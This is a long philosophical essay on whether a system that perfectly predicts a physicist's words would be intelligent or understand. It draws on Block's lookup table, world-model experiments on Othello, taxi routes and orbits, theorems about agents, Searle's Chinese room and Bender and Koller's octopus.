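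Drew McDermott argued in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) that the lookup-table example is less clear than it looks. He imagines starting with a program that models a human mind, rather than having people compile the table by acting out every reply. Programmers often speed up software by storing results instead of recomputing them. An automatic tool could apply this technique repeatedly until the program became one enormous table. McDermott sees no good reason to deny that this table has thoughts if we grant that the original program had them.

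Levesque's books show why this is puzzling. The small book already stores the sums of single digits, and we still call its method addition. We would still call it addition if the book also stored the sums of two-digit numbers. If we keep storing more sums, we end up with the book of 10²⁰⁰ entries, but no single step seems to be where the method stops being addition.

But a gradual change can still lead to a real difference. A man who loses his hairs one at a time ends up bald, although no single hair makes him so. The tool would also have to run the original program on every possible conversation to fill in the table, so any thinking could have happened then. Afterwards, only a search through a list remains, and it is the same whether the judge asks about the weather or quantum gravity. McDermott does show that calling the table stupid is a judgement about a kind of process, which Block has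 to defend and can't simply infer from the word "table".

### Intelligence as learning

The table has no intelligence under the definition that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what its designers built in, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from what it already knows. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. The table is the extreme case, since everything it does was built in and it never has to go beyond what it was given.

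Someone who could see only the table's behaviour would think it learned as fast as the physicist. Suppose the judge invents a card game, explains the rules, and plays a few hands. The physicist would be clumsy at first and then improve. The table would do the same, because the programmers stored her play for every game that anyone could explain in an hour. We can give the table a score of zero only if we know that it already contained the games. Chollet's definition therefore also implies Block's conclusion that behaviour alone doesn't determine whether a system is intelligent.

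This measure also separates intelligence from performance in systems that could exist. A system that needed a million times as much experience as the physicist to become equally good at physics would do her job as well as she does, but it would be much less intelligent by this measure. But an elderly mathematician who no longer picks up new skills can still reason well with the ones she has, and many people would call that intelligence too.

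### The definition and the inference

Behaviourists could try to repair their definition by making intelligence the capacity to respond sensibly without a memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this gives up behaviourism, because the memory limit concerns what happens inside the system. He also thinks the limit might exclude humans, because our brains may use methods that would need impossible resources on long enough tasks and that work in practice because real tasks are short.

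Behaviour can be evidence of intelligence even if a lookup table could in principle produce the same behaviour. Shieber compares two ways of thinking about intelligence. Some people see it as like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake through an hour of perfect Italian, because speaking that way is what fluency is. Others see it as like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a child can fake the symptoms to get out of school. Block's argument gives us good reason to side with the second group. But behaviour can still be excellent evidence of intelligence, as symptoms can be of a germ, if nothing else that exists could produce it.

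If a system small enough to physically exist gives the physicist's answers to long, unpredictable questions without help, it can't be looking up whole replies. Developers train a large language model on roughly ten trillion tokens of text, which contain at most 10¹³ different 100-token passages out of 10⁴⁷⁰ possible ones. The system has to construct most of its answers from smaller pieces, as the person with the small book constructs sums.

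The argument from size rules out the table, but it doesn't settle what kind of computation produces the responses. Near the end of his paper, Block imagines a computer that calculates the paths of all the elementary particles in someone's body and so behaves exactly as that person would. Because it can reuse the same equations, its memory need not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer, so the argument from size doesn't apply to it. Block wrote that this machine, too, is arguably not intelligent. He said the same of a computer that simulates a person by following a description of her psychology, but according to Shieber, he had decided by 2002 that this second claim went too far.

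## Does accurate prediction require a model of what produces the behaviour?

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that accurate prediction does require a model of what produces the behaviour. Predicting the next token well, he said, means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He accepted that this is statistics in a sense, but asked what about the world creates those statistics. People write what they write because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he held that a system could deduce all of these from predicting text.

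In *Why We Care About Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) recount the example of a detective story. At the end the detective names the murderer, so the next token is a name. A system has to keep track of the facts, the lies and the motives to give the right name a high probability, because always guessing a stock culprit such as the butler wouldn't work.

Suppose there are eight suspects. A system that ignores the plot gives each a probability of 1/8 and has a loss of 3 bits on the murderer's name. A system that knows how detective novels usually work (the first person the police arrest is rarely guilty, for instance) might give the murderer a probability of one third, for a loss of about 1.6 bits. A system that follows the clues and gives the murderer 95% has a loss of 0.07 bits. Knowing the genre accounts for nearly half of the possible improvement. Sutskever's argument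 is about the rest, which comes from following the clues.

Suppose the author changes one clue, so that the colonel's train arrives too late for him to be the murderer and the culprit is now the nephew. A system that follows the plot will change its answer, while one that relies on genre conventions will give the same answer. Correct answers on altered stories are therefore better evidence than a low loss on ordinary stories that a system follows the plot.

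### Kepler and the stenographer

The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler reduced Brahe's records to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with an imaginary stenographer who rewrites the records in shorthand. Both shorten the records, but only Kepler's laws improve anyone's understanding of the planets.

They define understanding a domain as having a mental model of its structure that helps to predict and compress data about it. They use "mental model" to mean an internal representation that preserves how the parts of the domain are connected. A novice driver may know that she should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid circulating through the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block its flow, so he can work out which repair would help.

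Compression follows from such a model because nobody needs to store what they can predict. If L(D) is the length of the raw data in bits, a model M compresses the data when

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D).

L(M) is the length of the model itself, and L(D | M) is the length of what the model leaves unexplained, which equals its total log loss on the data. Suppose Brahe's catalogue holds 10,000 positions of 30 bits each, or 300,000 bits. If Kepler's laws and the details of each orbit take 5,000 bits and leave 6 bits of error per position, the total is 65,000 bits. If the shorthand's key also takes 5,000 bits but each position then takes 12 bits, the total is 125,000 bits.

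Both totals are far below 300,000, and with other figures the shorthand might have produced the smaller one. The size of the file therefore doesn't show which kind of structure made it small. Kepler's laws can predict where Venus will be next month, whereas the shorthand only gives a quicker way to write the answer down. For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "shadow" of understanding and reject the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's dictum that comprehension is compression.

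A program that makes .zip files compresses text without understanding any of it, which is an obvious objection to treating compression as evidence of understanding. One reply is that even this program picks up real patterns, such as repeated strings and frequent symbols, and that researchers have turned an ordinary file compressor into a crude text generator. But those patterns are in the characters, not in what the text is about. We should therefore ask whether a language model has learned the structure of the world or only that of English.

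Knowledge of a notation can still be deep. In 1917 the logician Jean Nicod derived standard propositional logic from a single axiom with a single operator, "not both". His system is clumsy for everyday reasoning, since "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)", but finding it took insight into logic. Similarly, a system that had mastered English grammar would have learned something deep even if it knew nothing about planets.

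On this account, Sutskever is right that a good model of the world makes prediction easier, but successful prediction doesn't by itself show that a system has one. Queloz and Beckmann also expect systems trained only for accuracy to end up with "opaque understanding", meaning accurate models that are too complicated for anyone to explain. Human understanding tends to be simpler because people have to demonstrate it to others and teach it. A predictor of the physicist doesn't have to do either, so we shouldn't expect to find neat laws inside it.

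### An oracle that explains nothing

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch imagined that aliens had given us an oracle that predicts the result of any possible experiment but offers no explanations. If engineers gave it the design of a spaceship, it could tell them that the ship would explode on take-off, but not why or how to prevent it. They would have to work that out themselves and then ask the oracle about the new design.

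Deutsch added that the physical world is already an oracle of this kind, because anyone who builds the spaceship and launches it will learn what happens. An oracle that predicted the result would save a great deal of money, but scientists would still need theories to explain why things happen and to give them ideas about what to try next.

An oracle that perfectly predicts a physicist can provide explanations as well as forecasts, unlike one that predicts only spaceships. Engineers could ask it what the physicist would write if they gave her the failed design and a month to study it. If she would find the fault, the predicted report would explain it.

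Deutsch's oracle example shows that someone can have a prediction without an explanation. But he doesn't specify how the oracle works, so the example doesn't show that a machine could make such predictions without a model inside it. Researchers have had to train predictors and examine them to find out what they contain.

### From Othello to taxi routes

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" has several meanings. It can mean a representation of the current state of things, such as the position on a game board, or of how things change, such as the effect of each move. A world model also does not have to include every aspect of the environment.

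In an early experiment published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for the first kind in the board game Othello. They trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained probes, which are small separate models trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover which squares held which player's discs. When the researchers altered the internal activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, so the network was using this information to make its predictions.

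In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether such representations form a consistent whole. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination, then the compass direction of every turn. Transformers learned to predict the next direction.

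The models did extremely well on the usual tests. The next turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of start and destination 97% of the time. A probe correctly identified the intersection that model had reached in 91% of cases.

But two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow exactly the same continuations. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on a test of this, where the true map scores 1. It treated the same intersection as different places depending on the route taken to reach it.

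The researchers also added detours. At random points they replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. There was always still a way to the destination, and a driver with a mental map of the streets would have found it. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's journeys were valid. This fell to 66% when detours replaced 1% of the turns, and to 6% when they replaced 10%.

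A model trained on 91 million random routes, which also pass through streets that no sensible driver would take, did much better. Even when random legal turns replaced 75% of its choices, 74% of its journeys were valid. Yet it scored only 0.50 on the test with two routes to the same place. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted its routes, some streets had physically impossible orientations and others needed flyovers. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

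The same contrast appeared in two Othello models from the earlier work. The one trained on randomly generated games passed the new tests and played nearly perfect games even with detours. The one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, and it failed as soon as a detour was introduced. Strong players avoid bad moves, so their games leave out most of the positions that the rules allow.

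None of this could happen to a perfect predictor. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence, it generates exactly the routes the map allows. But a model can predict almost perfectly without having nearly the right map. They illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and continues until the board is full, so the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

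### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of the planets' orbits. Newton's law of gravitation explains them and also applies to falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems its predictions were almost exact, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton is

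F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already worked with forces should have needed only a few examples.

The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to see what law the predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same method recovered Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

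A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow practically the same orbit under very different forces. One could therefore call the test unfair, but this would only explain errors in the size of the force. A network that knew everything except the planet's mass could still have predicted a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

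The stronger objection is that the network didn't need a model of forces to predict its training data. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet followed a simple orbit that Kepler's laws are enough to predict. The experiment shows that a predictor can be nearly perfect without Newton's law, but it doesn't rule out that the network learned some other structure.

Vafa and colleagues have evidence that networks trained on Othello learn enough of the board to predict the next move, rather than the full board. They gave a pretrained network further training to output the full board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were still frequently the same as those on the real one. A system that only has to predict which moves are legal now doesn't need to distinguish between two boards with the same legal moves, even if they lead to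 different results ten moves later.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. One problem was how the earlier study had turned positions into tokens. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the trained network's tokens, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances, so it can't work out gravity either.

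They therefore trained networks on the coordinates themselves, in a simplified version of the task. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training mostly fixed this, because the networks learned to continue from slightly wrong positions.

The networks now predicted well, but the number of past positions they were given determined whether what they learned was more like Kepler's model, based on the ellipse, or Newton's, based on force. With the last 100 positions, the measurements of the ellipse, such as its longest and shortest diameters, could be read almost perfectly from the network's internal activity (R² about 0.998), and the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

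The mathematics of motion makes this unsurprising. If r₀ and r₁ are the last two positions, the next one is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²,

where Δt is the time between positions and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only two positions doesn't have enough points to draw an ellipse directly, so it has to compute something close to a. The formula also means that a is roughly a simple combination of the network's input and output, so a probe would probably find it in any accurate predictor of this type.

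The network with the longer memory predicted better, which matters more for Sutskever's argument. Fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than estimating a force from two. In this experiment, the network with the lower loss fitted ellipses instead of using the deeper law of force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data. They also had to know in advance which quantities to look for, and no network output an explicit law.

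### Theorems about agents

These experiments show what particular networks learned, whereas Sutskever's claim is about what any sufficiently good system must have learned. A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby addresses a similar question. They claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But according to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), they proved only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always does the same thing in the same state. By that standard, even a regulator that did the same thing in every state would count as a "model".

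More recent theorems assume an agent that does well in many different circumstances. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents whose environment changes, and measure performance by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. They prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment, meaning a model of what influences what. If the agent has no regret, the model is exact.

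Suppose a woman decides whether to take an umbrella by looking at a barometer. On ordinary days she only needs to know that low readings go with rain. Then, one sunny day, she learns that a child has pushed the needle down. If she knows that air pressure moves the needle, and that the needle doesn't cause rain, she will ignore the reading. Someone who knows only the correlation will take an umbrella anyway. Each such change tests another causal connection, and if someone chooses well after all of them, their choices reveal the whole set.

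Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They make the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can get from any state to any other, and there are at least two actions.
- The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these chances never change.
- The agent can see the complete state, and it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
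- For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

The theorem states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out the environment's probabilities. If P is the true chance that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible aims. Suppose a robot has a key that opens a sticky door 70% of the time. Before turning the key 100 times, it must commit to opening the door either more than k times or at most k times. A robot that always makes the best choice will pick "more than" when k is 69 and "at most" when k is 70. From this switch, an observer can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time without asking the robot for a probability.

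With n = 100 and no failures beyond the unavoidable ones (δ = 0), the formula guarantees an estimate within 6.5 percentage points for this door. If the robot succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the maximum error rises to 9.2 points, but goals of 10,000 steps reduce it to 0.9 points. For a rare outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the estimate from an ideal agent with goals of up to 100 steps could still be wrong by more than four times the true value.

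The requirement for long goals is essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next state need not reveal anything about the probabilities. If turning the key is the best way to open the door right now, such an agent turns it whether the key works 51% or 99% of the time.

They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained broke the theorem's assumptions, since every one failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the goals got longer, roughly as the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see their whole environment and to less general agents.

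The theorem shows that the probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices, which is less than the word "contain" suggests. The proof uses only those choices, so it applies equally to anything that would make the same ones. The same questions would recover the same probabilities from a lookup table that listed the robot's action for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows.

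### Which shortcuts survive?

The experiments and the theorems are consistent, because the theorems require success at far more tasks than the experiments test. A system can predict familiar cases using any shortcut that works on them, but each new kind of question rules out some shortcuts. A taxi model that has memorised the usual routes can predict the next turn, but not the detour a driver would take if a street were closed. A network that extends elliptical orbits can predict where a planet will be, but not what force acts on it.

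Training can have the same effect as testing. Williamson mentions a transformer that learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 12,769 such sums, and a network could store them all, but this one "discovers the Fourier transform", which amounts to placing the numbers around a circle and adding angles.

Researchers call the switch from one method to the other grokking. A network first seems only to memorise its training examples, then after a long time suddenly gets new ones right as well (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time.

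But Beckmann and Queloz conclude from studies of how language models work internally that general mechanisms and shallow rules of thumb exist side by side in the same system. We would therefore have to find out which of them produced any particular answer. Even if a few hard questions show that a model follows the plot of one novel, we can't assume that it follows the plot of the next.

On the strong reading, a perfect predictor of the physicist couldn't use any shortcut that ever gave a different answer from hers. If someone altered a clue in her data, the system would have to change its conclusion whenever she would change hers. Since a system small enough to exist can't store all her answers, it would need some way of working out how the things she reasons about depend on each other.

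But those dependencies are the ones she believes in, and she may be mistaken. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts sensibly given its own picture of the world, their method recovers that picture, whether or not it is true. Kepler thought that a magnetic force from the sun pushed the planets along their orbits. A perfect predictor of Kepler would have needed his ellipses and his magnetic force, but not Newton's law of gravitation.

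## If the behaviour matches, does anything understand, and what?

Suppose a system gives the same answers as the physicist, with the same probabilities, is small enough to exist, and works out its answers from representations of the things she reasons about. The philosopher John Searle would still have denied that running the right program is enough for it to understand physics. His argument doesn't depend on how the program works.

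### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer "no" because it had stored information about what people do in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story.

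Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols people pass in, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about a story as well as a native speaker would, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules doesn't understand the story either, since he does everything the computer does.

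The rules could just as well be a program that perfectly predicts a Chinese-speaking physicist, with the man in the room rolling dice to choose replies according to the predicted probabilities. He would then produce her explanations of quantum theory without knowing that they were about physics. Searle grants that the performance would be perfect but claims that the understanding would be zero, not partial like his own understanding of German.

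The most common response, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system might. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant.

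But part of a person can do things the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives an example from Jack Copeland: parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve them on paper. David Cole adds that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not describe Searle or draw on his memories and beliefs. According to this view, the virtual mind reply, any understanding belongs to a second mind that the running program creates.

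Searle objected that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He is correct that the replies don't prove that anything in the room understands Chinese, but he can't conclude that nothing does just because the man doesn't.

Our intuitions about the room may also mislead us because it is so slow. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. At one operation per second, the man would take more than 6,000 years per token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the argument to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Daniel Dennett went further, arguing that speed is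 essential to intelligence because a creature that can't react in time won't survive. Tim Maudlin replied that slowness doesn't rule out thinking. If aliens thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would still understand our own languages.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also argued that a simulation of a process is not the process. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

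Arithmetic seems to be a counterexample. A program that simulates a clerk adding 17 and 25 gets 42, which is as correct as the clerk's answer. Searle would have rejected this counterexample, because he held that a computer that prints "4" has no idea that "4" means 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the "weak AI" position, which holds that a computer's calculation is only "as-if calculation". The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines don't literally add, and held that we do the adding by using them.

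Someone who needs the total can use it, whatever we call it. Simulated rain is useless to a farmer because he needs water, and the simulation outputs only numbers that describe it. But a physicist's output consists of symbols, so if a simulation of her writes a valid proof, a journal can print it.

David Chalmers offers a general rule for telling the cases apart. A simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised and affect one another. A chess game played with bottle caps is a real game because only the moves matter, whereas a cake made of sawdust isn't a real cake, however closely the baker follows the recipe, because a cake also depends on its ingredients.

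Solving problems is like chess in this respect, so a perfect simulation of the physicist really does solve them. Consciousness might be like chess or like cake, and nobody has shown which. Whether understanding is like chess depends on what the word means. If it means having an internal model that supports the right conclusions when the facts change, it too depends only on organisation. If it also requires some experience of what the words mean, it raises the same problem as consciousness.

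Searle later argued that programs are purely formal, meaning that they specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, while minds have contents, such as the belief that it is raining. He concluded that a program alone is never enough to produce a mind, because form alone is never enough to produce content. Chalmers parodied this by arguing that recipes are also purely formal, that form is not enough for crumbliness, and that following a recipe therefore can't produce a crumbly cake. His point is that a running program, unlike a program on paper, is a physical process with causes and effects. The parody isn't entirely fair, because a recipe specifies flour and butter, whereas the same program can run on silicon chips or, in Searle's example, water pipes. But it does show that Searle needs a further argument to get from "programs are formal" to "running them can't produce a mind".

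Philosophers disagree about where meaning would come from if running a program could produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two families of theories. Internalist theories hold that a state gets its meaning from its connections to other states of the same system, so a state might represent kiwis because of its links to "bird" and "flightless". Externalist theories hold that the state has to be connected in the right way to actual kiwis. If they are right, putting the computer in a robot with cameras might give its states meaning. Searle replied that a camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man inside wouldn't know they came from a camera. But the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the robot lacks understanding, any more than it proved that the room did.

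### The octopus

Much of what language models learn comes from text, but Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system could not learn meaning from text alone. The paper takes meaning to be the relation between a linguistic form, such as a written sentence, and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. A system trained only to predict text receives the sentences but not the intentions, so it has only one side of this relation to learn from.

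They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts B off and answers A in B's place. The question is whether the octopus can, as *To Dissect an Octopus* puts it, "keep up the charade" indefinitely.

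The octopus, posing as B, can easily handle small talk. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, it might pass by replying with general praise. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to defend herself with them. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

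The octopus is not a perfect predictor. B would have had some advice to give, and if the octopus can't give it with the same probabilities as B, its predictions are wrong in the kind of rare situation that the strong reading includes. The example concerns whether a system could become a perfect predictor by learning from words alone, so it doesn't contradict the claim that such a predictor would perform as well as the person. Searle's argument assumes perfect performance, whereas Bender and Koller doubt that the octopus could ever achieve it.

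One reply is that the octopus has too little to learn from, because it has followed only two people's conversations. If it had tapped the cables of a million islanders who discussed hunting, injuries, tools and wild animals, it could combine what they wrote into advice for a case that none of them had described. Today anyone can send A's message to a chatbot and get sensible advice. This isn't a clean test of learning from text alone, because developers also train many chatbots on images and on people's ratings of their answers. But it no longer looks inevitable that a system trained mainly on text would fail to help with the bear. Bender and Koller can still answer that the advice makes sense only because A interprets it.

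Text also contains more than bare form. Bender and Koller think that a system trained on Java programs, without ever seeing what the programs do, could not learn to run one. But programmers often include tests in their code which state, for example, that sorting 3, 1, 2 must give 1, 2, 3. A system that learned to predict such tests would be learning what the program does. Bender and Koller could reply that tests supply some of the meaning, so the system is no longer learning from form alone. But then the same is true of much ordinary writing, because it records what happened when someone did something.

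An internalist can add that the octopus might learn how "bear" relates to "danger", "run" and "claws", and that these relations are a large part of what the word means. But relations alone may leave out part of a word's meaning. If someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout a library, nearly every sentence would still fit with the others. A reader who knew only the library could learn that most people write with the right hand, but couldn't find out which hand that is.

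People also use many words without direct experience of what they stand for. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other people in his community could tell them apart. If other people's knowledge can connect his word to the trees, perhaps it can do the same for a system that learned the word from their writing. But Putnam had seen many other trees, while the octopus has seen nothing on land.

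### The predictor and the character

If something does understand the physicist's answers, it need not be the predictor itself. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress, who can foresee another person's errors without being prone to them. A performer and her character can therefore differ in ability, and they can also differ in belief. An actress playing a flat-earther says that the earth is flat because she knows what such a person would say, not because she believes it. Similarly, a perfect predictor of the physicist can write that the missing factor is 2 without "believing" it, even if the physicist does.

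The pseudonymous writer Janus developed a similar distinction in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. Janus argued that GPT models are like the laws of physics, and are not agents with goals, servants that carry out orders, or oracles that answer questions, which is how earlier researchers had mostly imagined future AI. The laws of physics determine what happens to a person who falls off a ladder, but they are not a person and have no goals. Similarly, a model can continue a dialogue between Darth Vader and George Washington without being either of them. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

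Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a related proposal in *Role play with large language models* (2023), which suggests describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can say the character is lying or afraid without assuming that the model is. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. The model may say that it has thought of an object, but if the user regenerates its final answer several times, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. They therefore describe the model as maintaining a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on.

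The physicist would have chosen one object at the start. The text doesn't show which one, so even a perfect predictor given only the text has to divide its probability among all the objects that fit. No one reading a single game could tell the physicist from the predictor. But the predictor has no counterpart to the physicist's choice of object, so a system can match someone's words without matching each of their thoughts.

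Yudkowsky ended *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by rejecting the word "simulator". The closest he came to an argument was a comparison with a flint handaxe. Someone who can predict how the flint will chip doesn't do it by first becoming able to behave like any piece of flint and then working out which piece to be. Likewise, a system might predict the physicist without containing anything that works like her.

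One commenter on his post agreed that this could be true of a very advanced predictor, but asked whether existing models do their most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. The commenter suggested asking a model how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning through the same question step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from reproducing human reasoning on the page. The commenter expected each method to do better in some respects, because models have absorbed patterns in news stories that people don't notice, while written reasoning helps in other ways.

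Whether the intelligence belongs to the predictor or to the character it plays depends partly on how the system reaches its answer. If it can find the physicist's missing factor of 2 only by writing out her working, the reasoning takes place largely in the character's words. If it finds the error first and then works out how she would describe it, the ability belongs to the predictor, and playing the character is only one way to use it. A system could do both, even within a single answer.

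### Simulating the whole brain

Suppose the predictor simulates the physicist's entire brain, neuron by neuron, along with what she sees and hears. Each run produces one reply, and each possible reply is as likely in the simulation as it is from her. To estimate those probabilities, the system has to run the simulation many times. If she accepts 70% of her invitations, it needs about 900 runs to be within 3 percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time.

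Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes in turn. Pain, for example, is a state that injury typically produces and that makes a creature try to avoid further injury. If the simulation is complete, every state in the physicist's brain has a counterpart that plays the same role. On this view the simulated physicist thinks, and if she gets bad news, she is upset. The predictor is a separate program, which would have created 900 short-lived physicists to answer one question about an invitation.

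Searle considered this case too. He replaced the man's symbols with a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain and the man turns the valves according to a program. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. The simulation copies the pattern of neurons firing, but he held that understanding depends on the brain's power to cause mental states. He regarded thought as a biological product like milk, which a simulated cow would not produce. He allowed that Martians with different brain chemistry might also think, and so might an artificial brain with the same causal powers as ours.

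Thought experiments can support either answer. Ned Block imagined the people of China reproducing the activity of a brain by telephoning one another, with each call standing for a signal between neurons. It is hard to believe that the population as a whole would be in pain while nobody in it was. Cole answered with a story in which each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it just as hard to believe that the chemicals they pass to one another produce a person who understands English, but they would be wrong.

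In a harder case for the biological view, surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until none of the originals is left. His behaviour never changes. If he understood English at the start and not at the end, his understanding must have faded or stopped at some point without his ever mentioning it. Searle's supporters can accept this, since a device that produces the same signals might still lack whatever causes understanding. But they then have to explain what understanding adds to anything a person says or does.

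The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if a creature without understanding could behave in exactly the same ways, understanding gave our ancestors no advantage over it. But understanding could still have evolved, because brains that understand may have been the easiest way to produce the behaviour from the materials evolution had, even if another way was possible.

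We can't find out whether the simulated physicist is conscious by asking her. She would insist that she is, because the real one would. A perfect predictor that worked in some other way would produce the same claim, whether or not anything in it was conscious.

### Performance, understanding and consciousness

Experiments can at least partly answer questions about performance, such as whether the octopus can give useful advice about a bear, or whether a system can learn to predict people perfectly from text alone. Searle's room and the simulated brain don't raise such questions, because both thought experiments assume that the answers are right.

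People disagree about the systems reply, and about whether a word learned only from other words has its full meaning. Both disagreements are partly about how to use the word "understand" and partly about facts we can investigate, such as whether the predictor has a model of what it describes, and whether the reasoning happens in the predictor or only in the text it writes for a character.

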